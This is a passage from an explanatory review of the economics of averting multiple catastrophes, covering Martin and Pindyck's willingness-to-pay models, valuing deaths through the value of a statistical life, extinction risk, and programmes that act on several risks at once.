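|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.002 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Below 0.001, society spends less on each threat, the consumption effect is weaker, and a second threat raises effort per threat. Above 0.001, the consumption effect is stronger and a second threat lowers effort per threat.

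These numbers are extreme. Eliminating both kinds of pollution would use up all of society's income, and in the last row people live on 2% of it. The crossover point depends on these assumptions, so 0.001 shouldn't be treated as a threshold for any real threat. The example still shows that the effect of a second threat can be in either direction.

Tsur and Zemel also combine a mild threat, with D at 0.001, and a severe one, with D at 0.01. If the mild threat is the only one, society should devote effort of 0.4 to it. If the severe threat is also present, society should eliminate the severe threat at a cost of 0.5 and cut its effort on the mild one to 0.3. The stock behind the mild threat then settles at 20 instead of 10. Society should eliminate the severe threat whether or not the mild one exists.

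Here nothing offsets the consumption effect. The severe threat no longer adds to the long-run danger because society has eliminated it, but keeping it away costs half of income every year. If society had kept spending 0.4 on the mild threat, consumption would have been only 0.1.

### Why this does not contradict the 2015 result

In Martin and Pindyck's model, background risk always raises WTP if η is above 1. This is consistent with Tsur and Zemel's example, in which adding a severe threat makes society do less about a mild one. WTP is the amount society would pay to avert one threat while the others remain untouched, but in the example society also spends money responding to the severe threat. If society ignored the severe threat, or could do nothing about it, the added danger would raise the share of consumption it was willing to pay to reduce the mild one.

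In the 2015 model, society's response to other threats also reduces a programme's value, but never below what it would be if the programme's target were the only threat, which is why Aurland-Bredesen's lower bound holds. In Tsur and Zemel's example, effort on the mild threat is 0.3, below the 0.4 that would be right if it were the only threat.

The difference comes from how costs combine. When costs multiply, what people have already paid for one programme has no effect on whether the next is worthwhile, which is why the hurdle for the second programme did not depend on the cost of the first. Tsur and Zemel's costs add, so preventing one unit of pollution costs one unit of income no matter how little income remains. If costs multiplied in their example, the best effort on the mild threat would stay at 0.4 after the severe threat was eliminated.

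Spreading effort over time doesn't let an analyst evaluate each threat separately either. Each adjustment can be small even when the total effort is large, as Tsur and Zemel point out, so an analyst can judge it by its marginal cost and benefit. But both depend on c and r, which depend on what society is doing about every threat. An analyst who studied the mild threat alone would use a consumption of 0.6, when the right figure, with the severe threat eliminated, is 0.2.

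### Later dynamic models

Few later models seem to address the same choice. *Resource management under catastrophic threats* (2021) describes a rapidly growing literature on environmental catastrophes and finds that the best response depends strongly on what triggers an event, what happens afterwards and what form the damage takes. A planner dividing money among several threats therefore can't assume that one model fits them all.

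Much of the newer work models the danger more realistically. Sakhanda and Ricalde-Guerrero (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control of Jump-Diffusion Models for Pollution-Dependent Disasters*, start with disasters that arrive at a constant rate, then make the rate depend on pollution, and then let pollution fluctuate and jump at random. Climate economists have also modelled several dangers at once. *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* includes five possible abrupt changes in the climate, but the policy it studies, reducing carbon emissions, acts on all of them. Society therefore chooses how much to reduce emissions rather than which of five programmes to fund.

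The effects of safety efforts can also accumulate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a model in which the danger of extinction rises with consumption and falls as society builds up a stock of "safety goods". Danger first grows with the economy, then declines as people devote more resources to safety, unless an obstacle such as a failure to coordinate prevents them. Because the model combines all dangers into a single rate, it can be used to choose how much to spend on safety in total, but not how to divide the spending among threats.

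## Catastrophes that kill

The 2015 model counts only lost consumption, so Martin and Pindyck could include a pandemic only by converting its deaths into a fall in everyone's consumption. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (*The Economic Journal*, 2021), they derive this conversion and then build a model in which some catastrophes destroy consumption and others kill people. Each kind of threat still affects what society would pay to avert the other, but scaled benefits are no longer additive.

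### Converting deaths into lost consumption

The conversion starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $900 to cut their risk of dying by one in 10,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $9 million. Economists often infer the VSL from choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. A simpler method, counting a victim's lost earnings, leaves out the loss to the person who died, as *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* points out.

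Martin and Pindyck write the value of a statistical life (VSL) as s times a person's lifetime consumption. Most studies put s between 3 and 10, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. The resulting VSL roughly matches the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of about $9.7 million in 2017 dollars, although a study of soldiers' decisions to re-enlist found only $3 to $4 million.

The welfare formula alone can't value a death. When η is above 1, it assigns minus infinity to zero consumption. Giving the dead a welfare of zero instead would make dying an improvement, because the formula gives the living negative welfare. Martin and Pindyck therefore infer the welfare loss from the value of a statistical life (VSL). Someone who is just willing to pay p × VSL to remove a small risk p of death must lose as much welfare from the payment as from the risk. The welfare loss from a death therefore equals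 the VSL multiplied by the marginal utility of a dollar.

If consumption is 1, marginal utility is also 1, and a death costs s units of welfare for each year lost. Killing a share φ of the population costs sφ per person. If everyone instead loses a share x of consumption, the cost is [(1−x)^(1−η) − 1]/(η−1). The two are equal when

x = 1 − [sφ(η−1) + 1]^(1/(1−η))

With s at 7, the equivalent losses are:

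| Share of people killed | Equivalent loss if η = 2 | Equivalent loss if η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 80% | 85% | 62% |

The first row is consistent with the 17.5% that the 2015 paper used for the mega-virus. The equivalent loss is smaller when η is 4 because a given fall in consumption is worse when η is higher, while s fixes how bad a death is.

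The last row is hard to believe, since few people would consider a 62% fall in living standards as bad as the death of four-fifths of humanity. The conversion suits catastrophes that kill a small share of people, but human extinction needs separate treatment.

### A model with two kinds of catastrophe

The full model has contractions, which permanently cut everyone's consumption but kill nobody, and pandemics, which kill a random share of people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Without pandemics, the population grows at rate n. Total welfare is proportional to the number of people.

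Under the conversion, a dead person counts as someone suffering m times the hardship of a living one, where m = 1 + s(η−1). With s at 7 and η at 3, m is 15. This hardship continues forever. It also covers the descendants the victims would have had, because the model compares the actual population with what it would have been if no pandemic had ever struck.

Three rates determine the result:

- ρ = δ − n + g(η−1) is the rate R from the 2015 model, reduced by population growth.
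- a = λ(η−1)/(β+1−η) is what contractions add, as before.
- d = λ/(β+1), using the λ and β for pandemics, is the average share of people killed each year.

If society averts nothing, total hardship is m/(ρ−a) − (m−1)/(ρ−a+d). Averting pandemics sets d to zero and leaves 1/(ρ−a). The WTP to avert pandemics therefore satisfies

(1−w)^(1−η) = (ρ − a + md)/(ρ − a + d)

Contractions make ρ − a smaller, which raises the right-hand side and so the WTP.

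### The numbers

Martin and Pindyck assume that a pandemic kills 4% of people on average, which they take to be the American death rate in the 1918 influenza. Pandemics strike every 50 years on average in their low-risk case (λ = 0.02) and every 25 years in their high-risk case (λ = 0.04). They consider the higher rate because epidemiologists had warned that pandemics were becoming more likely. The chance that the next twenty years bring at least one pandemic that kills 4% or more of people is 14% in the low-risk case and 26% in the high-risk case.

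For contractions, they use Robert Barro and José Ursúa's historical data on falls in GDP of 10% or more, and extrapolate to smaller falls. The low-risk case uses data from 36 countries since 1870, and has a contraction every 13 years that destroys an average of 12% of consumption. The high-risk case uses only American data. Its contractions average 5% but come every three or four years, so they do more damage in total. The two kinds of catastrophe overlap, because some of the worst contractions came from wars that also killed vast numbers of people.

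With η at 3, δ at 5%, g at 2% and n at 1%, the formulas give these WTPs:

| What society averts | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, if there are no contractions | 6.3% | 11.4% |
| Pandemics, with contractions still to come | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| Contractions, if there are no pandemics | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| Contractions, with pandemics still to come | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Both | 28.6% | 38.3% |

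Martin and Pindyck read slightly different values from their graphs: 10% for pandemics and 23% for contractions in the low-risk case, and 18% and 31% in the high-risk case. As in the 2015 model, the WTP to avert both catastrophes isn't the sum of the separate WTPs. In the low-risk case, the separate figures sum to 33.3%, but society would pay only 28.6% to avert both.

The death toll behind these figures looks much too high for the United States. The usual estimate of American deaths in the 1918 influenza is about 675,000, or 0.65% of the population. Martin and Pindyck cite a historical study for a rate of 6.5%, which is probably a misreading of 6.5 per thousand. If the average toll were 0.65%, the WTP to avert pandemics would be 1.8% in the low-risk case and 3.8% in the high-risk case. Their average toll of 4% is closer to estimates for the whole world.

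The higher discount rate, 5% here compared with 2% in the 2015 paper, lowers WTP instead. At 2%, the low-risk WTP to avert pandemics would be 19.5% rather than 9.5%.

### Why each threat raises the value of averting the other

In the low-risk case, contractions raise the WTP to avert pandemics by half. At η = 4 they double it, from 5% to 10%. This happens because Martin and Pindyck keep the VSL proportional to consumption. If consumption halves, the VSL halves too, but with η at 3 an extra dollar adds eight times as much to welfare. A death therefore does four times as much harm to welfare in the poorer society.

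The reverse effect, that pandemics make averting contractions more valuable, is odder. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a contraction worsens the hardship of the dead as well as the living, and with η at 3 each dead person counts fifteen times as much as a living one. They cite bequests to justify linking the welfare of the dead to consumption. But they begin their account of the VSL by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to the dead than to the living, and their formula implies the opposite.

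Another way to value death reverses both effects. In a 2007 study of health spending, Robert Hall and Charles Jones added a constant to the welfare of being alive, so that living is better than death, which is assigned a value of zero. Suppose the constant makes a death today as bad as in Martin and Pindyck's model, and everything else matches their low-risk case. Contractions then lower the WTP to avert pandemics from 20% to 14%, because poorer people have less to lose by dying and find it harder to pay. Pandemics lower the WTP to avert contractions from 21.1% to 20.9%, because fewer people are alive to benefit.

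Evidence on how the VSL changes with income could help settle which version is right. A 1% rise in income raises the VSL by 1% in Martin and Pindyck's version and by about 3% in the alternative. They cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.6%, which fit their version better, but they also cite Louis Kaplow's argument that estimates so low are inconsistent with η above 1. The claim that deadly and economic threats reinforce each other is therefore less secure than the same claim about two economic threats.

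### Why benefits no longer add

In the 2015 model, each catastrophe worsens the hardship left by earlier ones, so every threat adds its own amount to a single rate. Deaths don't add up this way, because a second pandemic cannot kill people who died in the first. Converting deaths into consumption losses in advance, as the 2015 paper did, ignores this. In the low-risk case, doing so would raise the WTP to avert pandemics from 9.5% to 12%.

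Costs still multiply, but society has to calculate total welfare for each option and choose the highest. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, an early draft of the same work, do this for two threats from the 2015 list. The mega-virus now kills 5% of people on average, nuclear terrorism only reduces consumption, and averting either costs 5% of consumption. Growth, discounting and population growth are all 2%. With η at 4, their formulas give:

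| Society averts | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −8.956 |
| Nuclear terrorism | −8.606 |
| Mega-virus | −7.560 |
| Both | −7.558 |

Averting both the virus and nuclear terrorism is best, but only by a small margin. Society would pay 6.3% of consumption to avert nuclear terrorism while the virus remains a threat, and 5.01% of its remaining consumption after averting the virus. Under the "benefits add, costs multiply" rule, the second figure would be 4.7%, which is below the cost, so society would wrongly reject the programme to avert nuclear terrorism.

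The mistake would cost society only about 0.01% of consumption, so the old rule is still a useful approximation here. The value of s matters more. If it is 3 instead of 7, society should avert nuclear terrorism but not the virus.

### Can the VSL measure mass death?

The VSL is estimated from choices about tiny risks. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (2026) gives one in 10,000 as a typical change in the yearly risk of dying. A pandemic that kills 4% of people poses a risk 400 times as large. Martin and Pindyck reply that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They also use the VSL only to set s, and calculate the WTP from the full welfare formula instead of multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths.

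Their first reply works better before a pandemic than during one. In the low-risk case, an average person's chance of dying in a pandemic is about 0.08% a year, not far outside the range that the VSL studies cover. Once an average pandemic has begun, the chance is 4%.

Economists also disagree about whether the usual VSL is too high or too low for large risks. The Regulatory Review's *COVID VSLs and the Undervaluation of Pandemic Risk* (2020) argues that the VSL may understate what people would pay to avoid larger risks. Hammitt, in *Valuing Mortality Risk in the Time of COVID-19*, lists the size of the risk as one reason the usual VSL might be too high. People would pay more in total to escape a larger risk, but less per unit of risk, because each payment leaves them with less money. Martin and Pindyck cite a study that estimated the VSL at $8.4 million but found that a person would pay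 only $447,000 to escape certain death.

The Regulatory Review and Hammitt agree that people would pay more to avoid deaths they particularly dread. The VSL studies, which rely heavily on workplace accidents, don't capture this.

A second objection is that the VSL gives absurd totals. At s = 7, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck concede that adding up individual VSLs overstates what society would pay when many lives are at stake, but they answer that the WTP remains large with a much smaller s. At s = 2, where the total value of lives is roughly that of future GDP, the WTP is 3.0% in the low-risk case and 6.2% in the high-risk case.

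A life is also worth less in the model than the $3,000 trillion suggests. Martin and Pindyck convert s into dollars by multiplying annual consumption by 40, without discounting. Their model does discount, so in the low-risk case all future consumption is worth only about 20 years of today's. A death then counts as a loss of just under $6 million, well below the figure American regulators use.

### Population growth

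With η above 1, total welfare is a negative number proportional to the population, so adding people appears to make society worse off. Martin and Pindyck accepted this in the 2019 version of their paper, noting that some environmentalists also regard population growth as harmful, but withdrew the claim in the 2020 version. Adding a large enough constant to everyone's welfare makes population growth look good instead, and nothing observable determines the constant.

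The constant doesn't affect any WTP, because Martin and Pindyck in effect add it for the dead as well as the living. It therefore multiplies the population that would have existed without pandemics, which is the same under every policy. This lets them count deaths as bad without deciding whether more births would be good.

Population growth still affects the WTPs because future losses get more weight when more people will bear them. In the 2017 draft's example with η at 2, society would pay 26.5% of consumption to avert the mega-virus if the population grows at 2% a year, and 14.8% if it doesn't grow. An analyst who gives less weight to people not yet born would therefore get a lower figure.

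### What COVID-19 added

COVID-19 killed about 1.1 million Americans by the end of 2022, or a third of 1% of the population. With s at 7 and η at 3, that is equivalent to a 2.2% fall in everyone's consumption. COVID-19 was much less deadly than the average pandemic in the model, but it did far more economic damage than the model allows for. Martin and Pindyck acknowledged in 2020 that a serious pandemic can reduce the survivors' consumption, and said they could extend the model to include this. If each pandemic also permanently cut consumption by 2%, the low-risk WTP would rise from 9.5% to 10.7%.

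The pandemic also made the choice of VSL a practical problem. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* modelled risks of death approaching 1% in a single year and reduced the value of each further cut in risk instead of using a constant VSL. Hammitt adds that most victims were elderly and many people had lost income, both of which might justify a lower VSL. Martin and Pindyck's model ignores age and treats everyone as equally rich before a catastrophe.

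That second simplification matters for global estimates. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* values deaths in each country at that country's VSL, so the United States dominates the total partly because Americans are rich. A society choosing programmes by such totals would favour averting threats to rich countries.

*Vaccine Progress, Stock Prices, and the Value of Ending the Pandemic* (Acharya et al., 2024) takes a newer approach, estimating the value of ending a pandemic from how share prices responded to progress on vaccines. Share prices reflect what investors expected from a real pandemic, whereas estimates of the VSL come mostly from everyday risks.

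Martin and Pindyck's main practical conclusion, that governments spend too little on pandemics, doesn't depend on their highest figures. Even with the lower American death toll from 1918 and s at only 2, the low-risk WTP is about 0.5% of consumption, or $70 billion a year. The whole budget of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion in 2018. Martin and Pindyck also cite several studies which concluded that spending much less than their WTP would greatly reduce the risk.

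## Catastrophes that could end humanity

A pandemic that kills 4% of people leaves the other 96% to face the next catastrophe, but extinction leaves no survivors. A society that escapes one cause of extinction gains little if another kills everyone soon afterwards. Averting one extinction risk can therefore make averting another more worthwhile, and two programmes that each fail the separate test may even be worth carrying out together. In the 2015 model, by contrast, averting one catastrophe always makes averting another less worthwhile if η is above 1.

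### Two extinction risks, worked through

Suppose each year of human life is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 forever after, and society discounts the future at rate δ. If the yearly risks of extinction from independent causes are r₁, r₂ and so on, the expected value of the future is

V = 1/(δ + r₁ + r₂ + …)

Extinction risk works like extra discounting, because a year that may never come counts for less. Suppose the discount rate δ and each of two extinction risks are 1% a year, and each programme to avert a risk costs 35% of the yearly value of life that remains after paying for any other programme.

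| Society averts | Value before costs | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| One | 50.0 | 32.5 |
| Both | 100.0 | 42.3 |

Removing the first risk adds 16.7, and removing the second adds 50, three times as much, because people who survive it no longer face the other risk. Either programme alone makes society slightly worse off, so both fail when tested separately, but carrying out both raises the value of the future by 27%.

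The contrast is greater when there are more risks. With ten such risks, removing the first raises the value of the future from 9.1 to 10, while removing the tenth raises it from 50 to 100.

When η is below 1, the arithmetic is exactly the same as for ordinary catastrophes. Each programme has a scaled benefit of r/(δ + Σr), or one third, and a cost of 0.35, for a benefit-cost ratio of 0.95. That is below the hurdle of 1 for a programme on its own but above the hurdle of 0.67 once society has averted the other risk. The arithmetic matches because the welfare formula gives zero consumption a welfare of zero when η is below 1, so a catastrophe that destroys all consumption in Martin and Pindyck's model adds its arrival rate to the denominator, just as r does here.

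The result depends on how costs combine. If the two costs added up to 70%, averting both risks would be worth only 30, so the pair would fail too. When costs add, one programme can still make another worthwhile, but only if the first achieves enough for its cost. Suppose averting the first risk costs 10% instead of 35%. Averting it alone is then worth 45 and averting both is worth 55, so the 35% programme is worth adding even though it fails on its own.

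### Why the 2015 model can't take extinction as it stands

When η is above 1, counting extinction as zero makes it look like a gain, and the same is true of a single death. In the 2015 model, with η at 2, growth and discount rates of 2% and no other threats, welfare is −25. Adding a 1% yearly risk of extinction raises it to −20.

Treating extinction as a fall in consumption to zero has the opposite problem, because society would then give up almost everything to remove even the smallest risk. The conversion from deaths to lost consumption doesn't help either, because it already gives results that are hard to believe for catastrophes that kill most people.

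The usual repair is to count extinction as zero but add Hall and Jones's constant for the value of being alive, written here as L:

u(C) = L + C^(1−η)/(1−η)

The constant didn't affect any WTP in Martin and Pindyck's work on pandemics, but with extinction it determines how much there is to lose.

One way to set L is to use the VSL. If a year of life is worth seven times a year's consumption and η is 2, then L is 8, and life is worse than death only below an eighth of today's consumption. But the VSL measures what people would pay to protect their own lives, and most of the value of avoiding extinction may lie in the lives of people not yet born. Someone who gives those people no weight should count only the remaining years of those alive now. Martin and Pindyck say they have nothing new to add on how society should value the existence of future people, and know of no consensus.

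### Costs paid out of consumption

The worked example measured costs as shares of the value of life, which makes them look smaller than they would as shares of consumption. With L at 8 and η at 2, giving up 10% of consumption is a loss of only 1.6% of the yearly value of life. A 35% loss of that value is equivalent to giving up 71% of consumption.

When society pays in consumption, the first programme again makes people poorer, so the second tax hurts more. The next table uses the same two risks and discount rate, with no growth.

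| Cost of each programme (share of consumption) | Avert neither | Avert one | Avert both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 233 | 323 | 563 |
| 60% | 233 | 275 | 175 |

At 35%, the second programme adds far more than the first. At 60%, as with ordinary catastrophes, averting one risk is best and averting both is worse than averting neither.

The formulas imply that, when the next programme is small, the first programme makes it more attractive if the share the first removes from δ + Σr is more than 8/7 of the first's cost. If its cost is small, the first programme is worth carrying out when that share is more than about 1/7 of its cost. An extinction programme therefore has to remove roughly eight times its break-even share before it strengthens the case for others. The multiple is 22 if η is 4, and if η is 1, any worthwhile programme strengthens the case.

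Suppose there are two extinction risks, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring per year, and the discount rate is 2%. Society would give up as much as 24% of consumption to remove one of them. But removing it makes other small programmes against extinction more attractive only if removing it costs less than about 4% of consumption. Cheap and effective programmes against extinction are therefore complements, but some programmes that pass a cost-benefit test are not.

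### Small risks barely interact

Before costs, removing the second of two risks is worth (δ + r₁ + r₂)/δ times as much as removing the first. The ratio is 3 in the worked example, where the risks are as large as the discount rate. With two risks of 0.1% a year, it depends on how much society discounts:

| Discount rate (δ) | Value of removing the second risk, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 times |
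| 1% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1% | 3 times |

At the 2% rate in the 2015 paper, an analyst who ignored the interaction would make only a small mistake. People who think the distant future matters almost as much as the present use a much lower rate, and for them the interaction is large even when each risk is small.

The same pattern appears without any discounting if society faces a single dangerous period and wants to survive all of it. The chance of surviving is then the product of the chances of surviving each risk. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an extreme example in which society has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% does more good than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the overall chance of survival 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

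They also work out how to divide a fixed budget when each dollar spent on a risk adds as many percentage points to the chance of surviving it as the last dollar did. For each risk, they divide the chance of survival by the number of points a dollar adds. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio, until that ratio rises to match the next lowest. If the risks cost the same to reduce, society should therefore spend more on those it is least likely to survive.

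People find this difficult. In the first experiment, 783 Americans each divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, in six problems. On average, they spread the money too evenly. They responded fairly well to how cheaply each risk could be reduced, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the weight that the best allocations required. Rewording the problem to emphasise survival didn't remove the pattern.

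This error matters less when every risk is modest. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, reducing the larger risk by one percentage point is worth 10% more than reducing the smaller one by the same amount. Toby Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term future, that the effect makes little difference when all the risks are close to zero.

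*A critique of The Precipice* quotes a rule from the main text of Ord's book that each risk should get resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which is more tractable. For large risks, these contributions may not be proportional to the probabilities. Independent risks of 50% and 10%, for example, give a total of 55%. Removing the larger would cut the total by 45 points and removing the smaller would cut it by 5. Measured this way, the contributions are nine to one, although the probabilities are only five to one. The critique instead objects that Ord puts a great deal of work into estimating probabilities and hardly any into estimating tractability, which he admits is a key input.

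### Danger in later centuries

Future risks can also count as background risk, because surviving this century is worth less if humanity is likely to die out in the next one, whatever the cause.

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad uses a model from Ord in which each century is worth v and carries the same extinction risk r. In this model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v, whether r is 20% or 2%. When r is higher, cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes more risk, but the expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

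A programme that removes a fixed amount of extinction risk, such as one percentage point from a particular disease, is worth less when the total risk is higher, because humanity can expect a shorter future. If v is the value of one century of human existence, the programme is worth 0.5v when the total risk is 2% a century and only 0.05v when it is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who believe extinction risk is very high have, other things equal, less reason to think that reducing it is enormously valuable.

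The gap widens if later centuries are better than this one. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% a century, but about 50,000v if it is 0.2%. If value did not grow and the risk started at 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of v.

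The future can be valuable despite high risk now if the danger is temporary. By Thorstad's formulas, if the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v, where v is the value of one century. It would be worth 0.1v if the risk stayed at 20%, and 2.8v if the dangerous period lasted ten centuries. Programmes that reduce risk now and programmes that would make later centuries safe are therefore strong complements. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon, and much of the disagreement about the value of preventing extinction is about this forecast.

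Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he later revised with Philip Trammell, models how such a dangerous period might end. In the 2020 version, faster economic growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances of surviving in the long run, and even brief stagnation substantially lowers them. If that is right, an economic catastrophe that slows growth also makes extinction more likely, so averting it is worth more than the consumption it would save. But the model also has a case in which danger grows so fast with the economy, and research yields so little, that catastrophe is inevitable, and averting one extinction risk would only delay extinction.

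### When only one of the threats is extinction

Most threats on a government's list would leave survivors. The risk of extinction reduces the value of averting those threats, because they can do harm only while people exist.

Extinction risk lowers society's willingness to pay (WTP) to avert the mega-virus from the 2015 list. With η at 2 and the six other threats present, the WTP is 15.9% of consumption without extinction risk, 15.4% with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and 12.1% with a risk of 1%. The only change to the 2015 formula is to add the yearly extinction risk to the denominator, R − Σa. The constant L drops out because the virus in this model doesn't affect whether humanity survives. Background risk from ordinary catastrophes raises the WTP, because it leaves people alive but poorer.

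Other threats also reduce what society would pay to avoid extinction. Suppose it could remove an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, with L at 8 and growth and discounting at 2%. It would pay 42% of consumption if it faced no other threats, but only 32% with all seven of Martin and Pindyck's threats present. The other threats reduce the welfare gain from removing the risk by only 4%, but they also leave people poorer, so giving up the same share of consumption lowers welfare about 50% more.

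The constant L also makes a year of life worth more relative to consumption as people become richer. With L at 8 and η at 2, a year of life is worth 7 times a year's consumption today. That multiple would rise to 15 if consumption doubled and fall to 3 if consumption halved. Averting an economic catastrophe therefore increases what people would later pay to survive. The same trade-off arises in a 2016 model by Jones that Martin and Pindyck describe, in which research can raise consumption but might also cause a catastrophe that kills everyone.

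Some catastrophes would leave people alive in a permanently bad future, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* treats existential catastrophes, which include extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential, as differing in probability but not in severity. This lets analysts rank them by probability, but the value of averting extinction depends heavily on what would happen instead.

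We can change the worked example by replacing one of its two extinction risks with a 1% yearly risk of a permanent change for the worse. Each year of life after the change has a value of x instead of 1, and the other extinction risk continues as before.

| Yearly value of life after the change (x) | Value of the future if society averts nothing | Value if it averts only extinction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
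| 0.5 | 41.7 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| −0.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| −1 | 16.7 | 0 | −16.7 |

If society has removed the risk of the permanent change, averting extinction is worth 50 in every row. The two programmes are therefore complements in every row, and more strongly so when the change would be worse. In the third row, averting extinction has no value until society deals with the other risk. In the last row it does harm, because people go on living in a world that is worse than extinction. Few people think the average future is that bad, but a large enough chance of a very bad future would give the same result.

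### The "dead anyway" effect

In the analysis so far, a higher risk of extinction from other causes has reduced the benefit, before costs, of each programme to prevent extinction. But people who will probably die soon have little use for money, which raises their willingness to pay (WTP).

A person with a fatal disease may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure, because unspent money will probably be of little use to them. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) calls this the dead-anyway effect. In the paper's example, a person who has wealth of 50 and values money more if they live than if they die would pay 15.7 to cut their risk of death by 6.25 percentage points, from 25% to 18.75%. By the same formulas, they would pay 13.7 for an equal cut from 6.25% to zero, and 31.1 for an equal cut from 90%.

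A second effect, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the high-payment effect, works against this one. When a few people face a large risk and must pay to reduce it themselves, the payments make them much poorer and so less willing to pay more. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare groups in which the same expected number of deaths is spread over more or fewer people, with an average risk of 1%. Concentrating the risk raises total WTP if a programme cuts the risk by a tenth, because the dead-anyway effect is stronger, but lowers it if the programme cuts the risk by a quarter.

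For extinction, the strength of the dead-anyway effect depends on when society pays for prevention. Suppose a society faces a single dangerous period in which an asteroid or a virus could cause extinction, and any money it doesn't spend on prevention is useful only to survivors. A greater danger from the virus then reduces the value of stopping the asteroid and the value of the unspent money in the same proportion, so the amount society would pay to stop the asteroid doesn't depend on the virus.

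In the worked example, society pays every year for as long as it exists. A second extinction risk lowers the WTP to remove the first from 50% of the yearly value of life to 33%. This result already includes the dead-anyway effect, since the payments also stop at extinction. If society instead had to make the whole sacrifice at the start, before either catastrophe could occur, nothing would offset the loss of benefit, and the most it would give up would fall by two-thirds, from 50 years' worth of value to 16.7.

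Individuals are in a different position because they can leave money to others. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, find that, under reasonable assumptions, a background risk of death lowers the value of a statistical life, substantially if the risk is large and negligibly if it is small. Because people place some value on the money they leave behind, background risk reduces the benefit of a safety measure by more than it reduces the cost.

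The dead-anyway effect can reverse. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) consider a person who can't buy life insurance and whose family depends on earnings that would stop at death. Money may then matter more if the person dies, so a higher risk of death makes them less willing to spend it on safety. Breyer and Felder call the evidence on how WTP changes with risk inconclusive. In one survey they cite, most people offered more when the initial risk was smaller. Neither complication applies to extinction, because it would leave no heirs and no insurer.

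Pratt and Zeckhauser warn governments not to follow the dead-anyway effect when taxpayers fund treatment for a few people in great danger, because taxpayers still value the money being spent, even though the patients' own money may have lost most of its value to them. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that people who didn't yet know their own risk and expected to be equally rich would want the last dollar spent on each group to reduce risk by the same amount.

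The people who pay to reduce a shared risk of extinction are also the people in danger. If they are likely to die soon, only the money they would have used later is worth less to them. Food and medicine do good this year even if humanity ends the next, but a railway that takes twenty years to build may never be used. A society that thinks extinction is likely soon therefore gives up less if it pays for prevention by cutting long-term investment than by cutting what people consume today.

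## Catastrophes with connected causes

In the 2015 model, a pandemic makes a later flood worse by leaving people poorer, but it doesn't make the flood more likely. Real catastrophes can be connected more directly. One programme may reduce several risks, or reduce one and raise another, and one catastrophe may set off another. Martin and Pindyck's method can handle these links, although scaled benefits then don't always add up across programmes.

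### One programme that lowers several risks

Martin and Pindyck valued partial programmes by splitting one threat into two. They point out that two independent threats can also be merged into a single threat, whose arrival rate is the sum of the two rates and whose damage is sometimes of one kind and sometimes of the other.

Suppose that disease surveillance would prevent 20% of mega-viruses and 50% of bioterrorist attacks. With the arrival rates from the list of seven threats, it would stop 0.004 pandemics and 0.02 attacks a year. Merged, these form one threat that arrives 0.024 times a year and is a pandemic one time in six. Surveillance removes this merged threat completely, so the earlier rules apply to it. Its scaled benefit is

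B = Σ pᵢBᵢ

where pᵢ is the share by which the programme cuts risk i. With η at 2, that is 0.2 × 0.189 + 0.5 × 0.049, or 0.062, which corresponds to a WTP of 5.9% of consumption. Pandemics are only a sixth of the events prevented but account for about 60% of the benefit.

If surveillance costs 4% of consumption, K is 0.042. A health ministry that counted only the pandemics would find a benefit of 0.038, and a security agency that counted only the attacks would find 0.024, so both would reject the programme. Yet the full benefit is about one and a half times the cost. The earlier rule, that the separate test never wrongly rejects a programme if η is at least 1, holds only when the WTP includes all of the programme's effects.

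Programmes can also share costs. Martin and Pindyck put the cost of averting nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism at 3% of consumption each, and both figures include more surveillance and intelligence work. At η = 4, society would pay at most 1.9% of consumption to avert bioterrorism after averting the catastrophes in the best set. If the programme against nuclear terrorism already covered more than about a third of the bioterrorism programme's cost, the extra cost would fall below 1.9% and society should avert both.

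### Two programmes that act on the same risk

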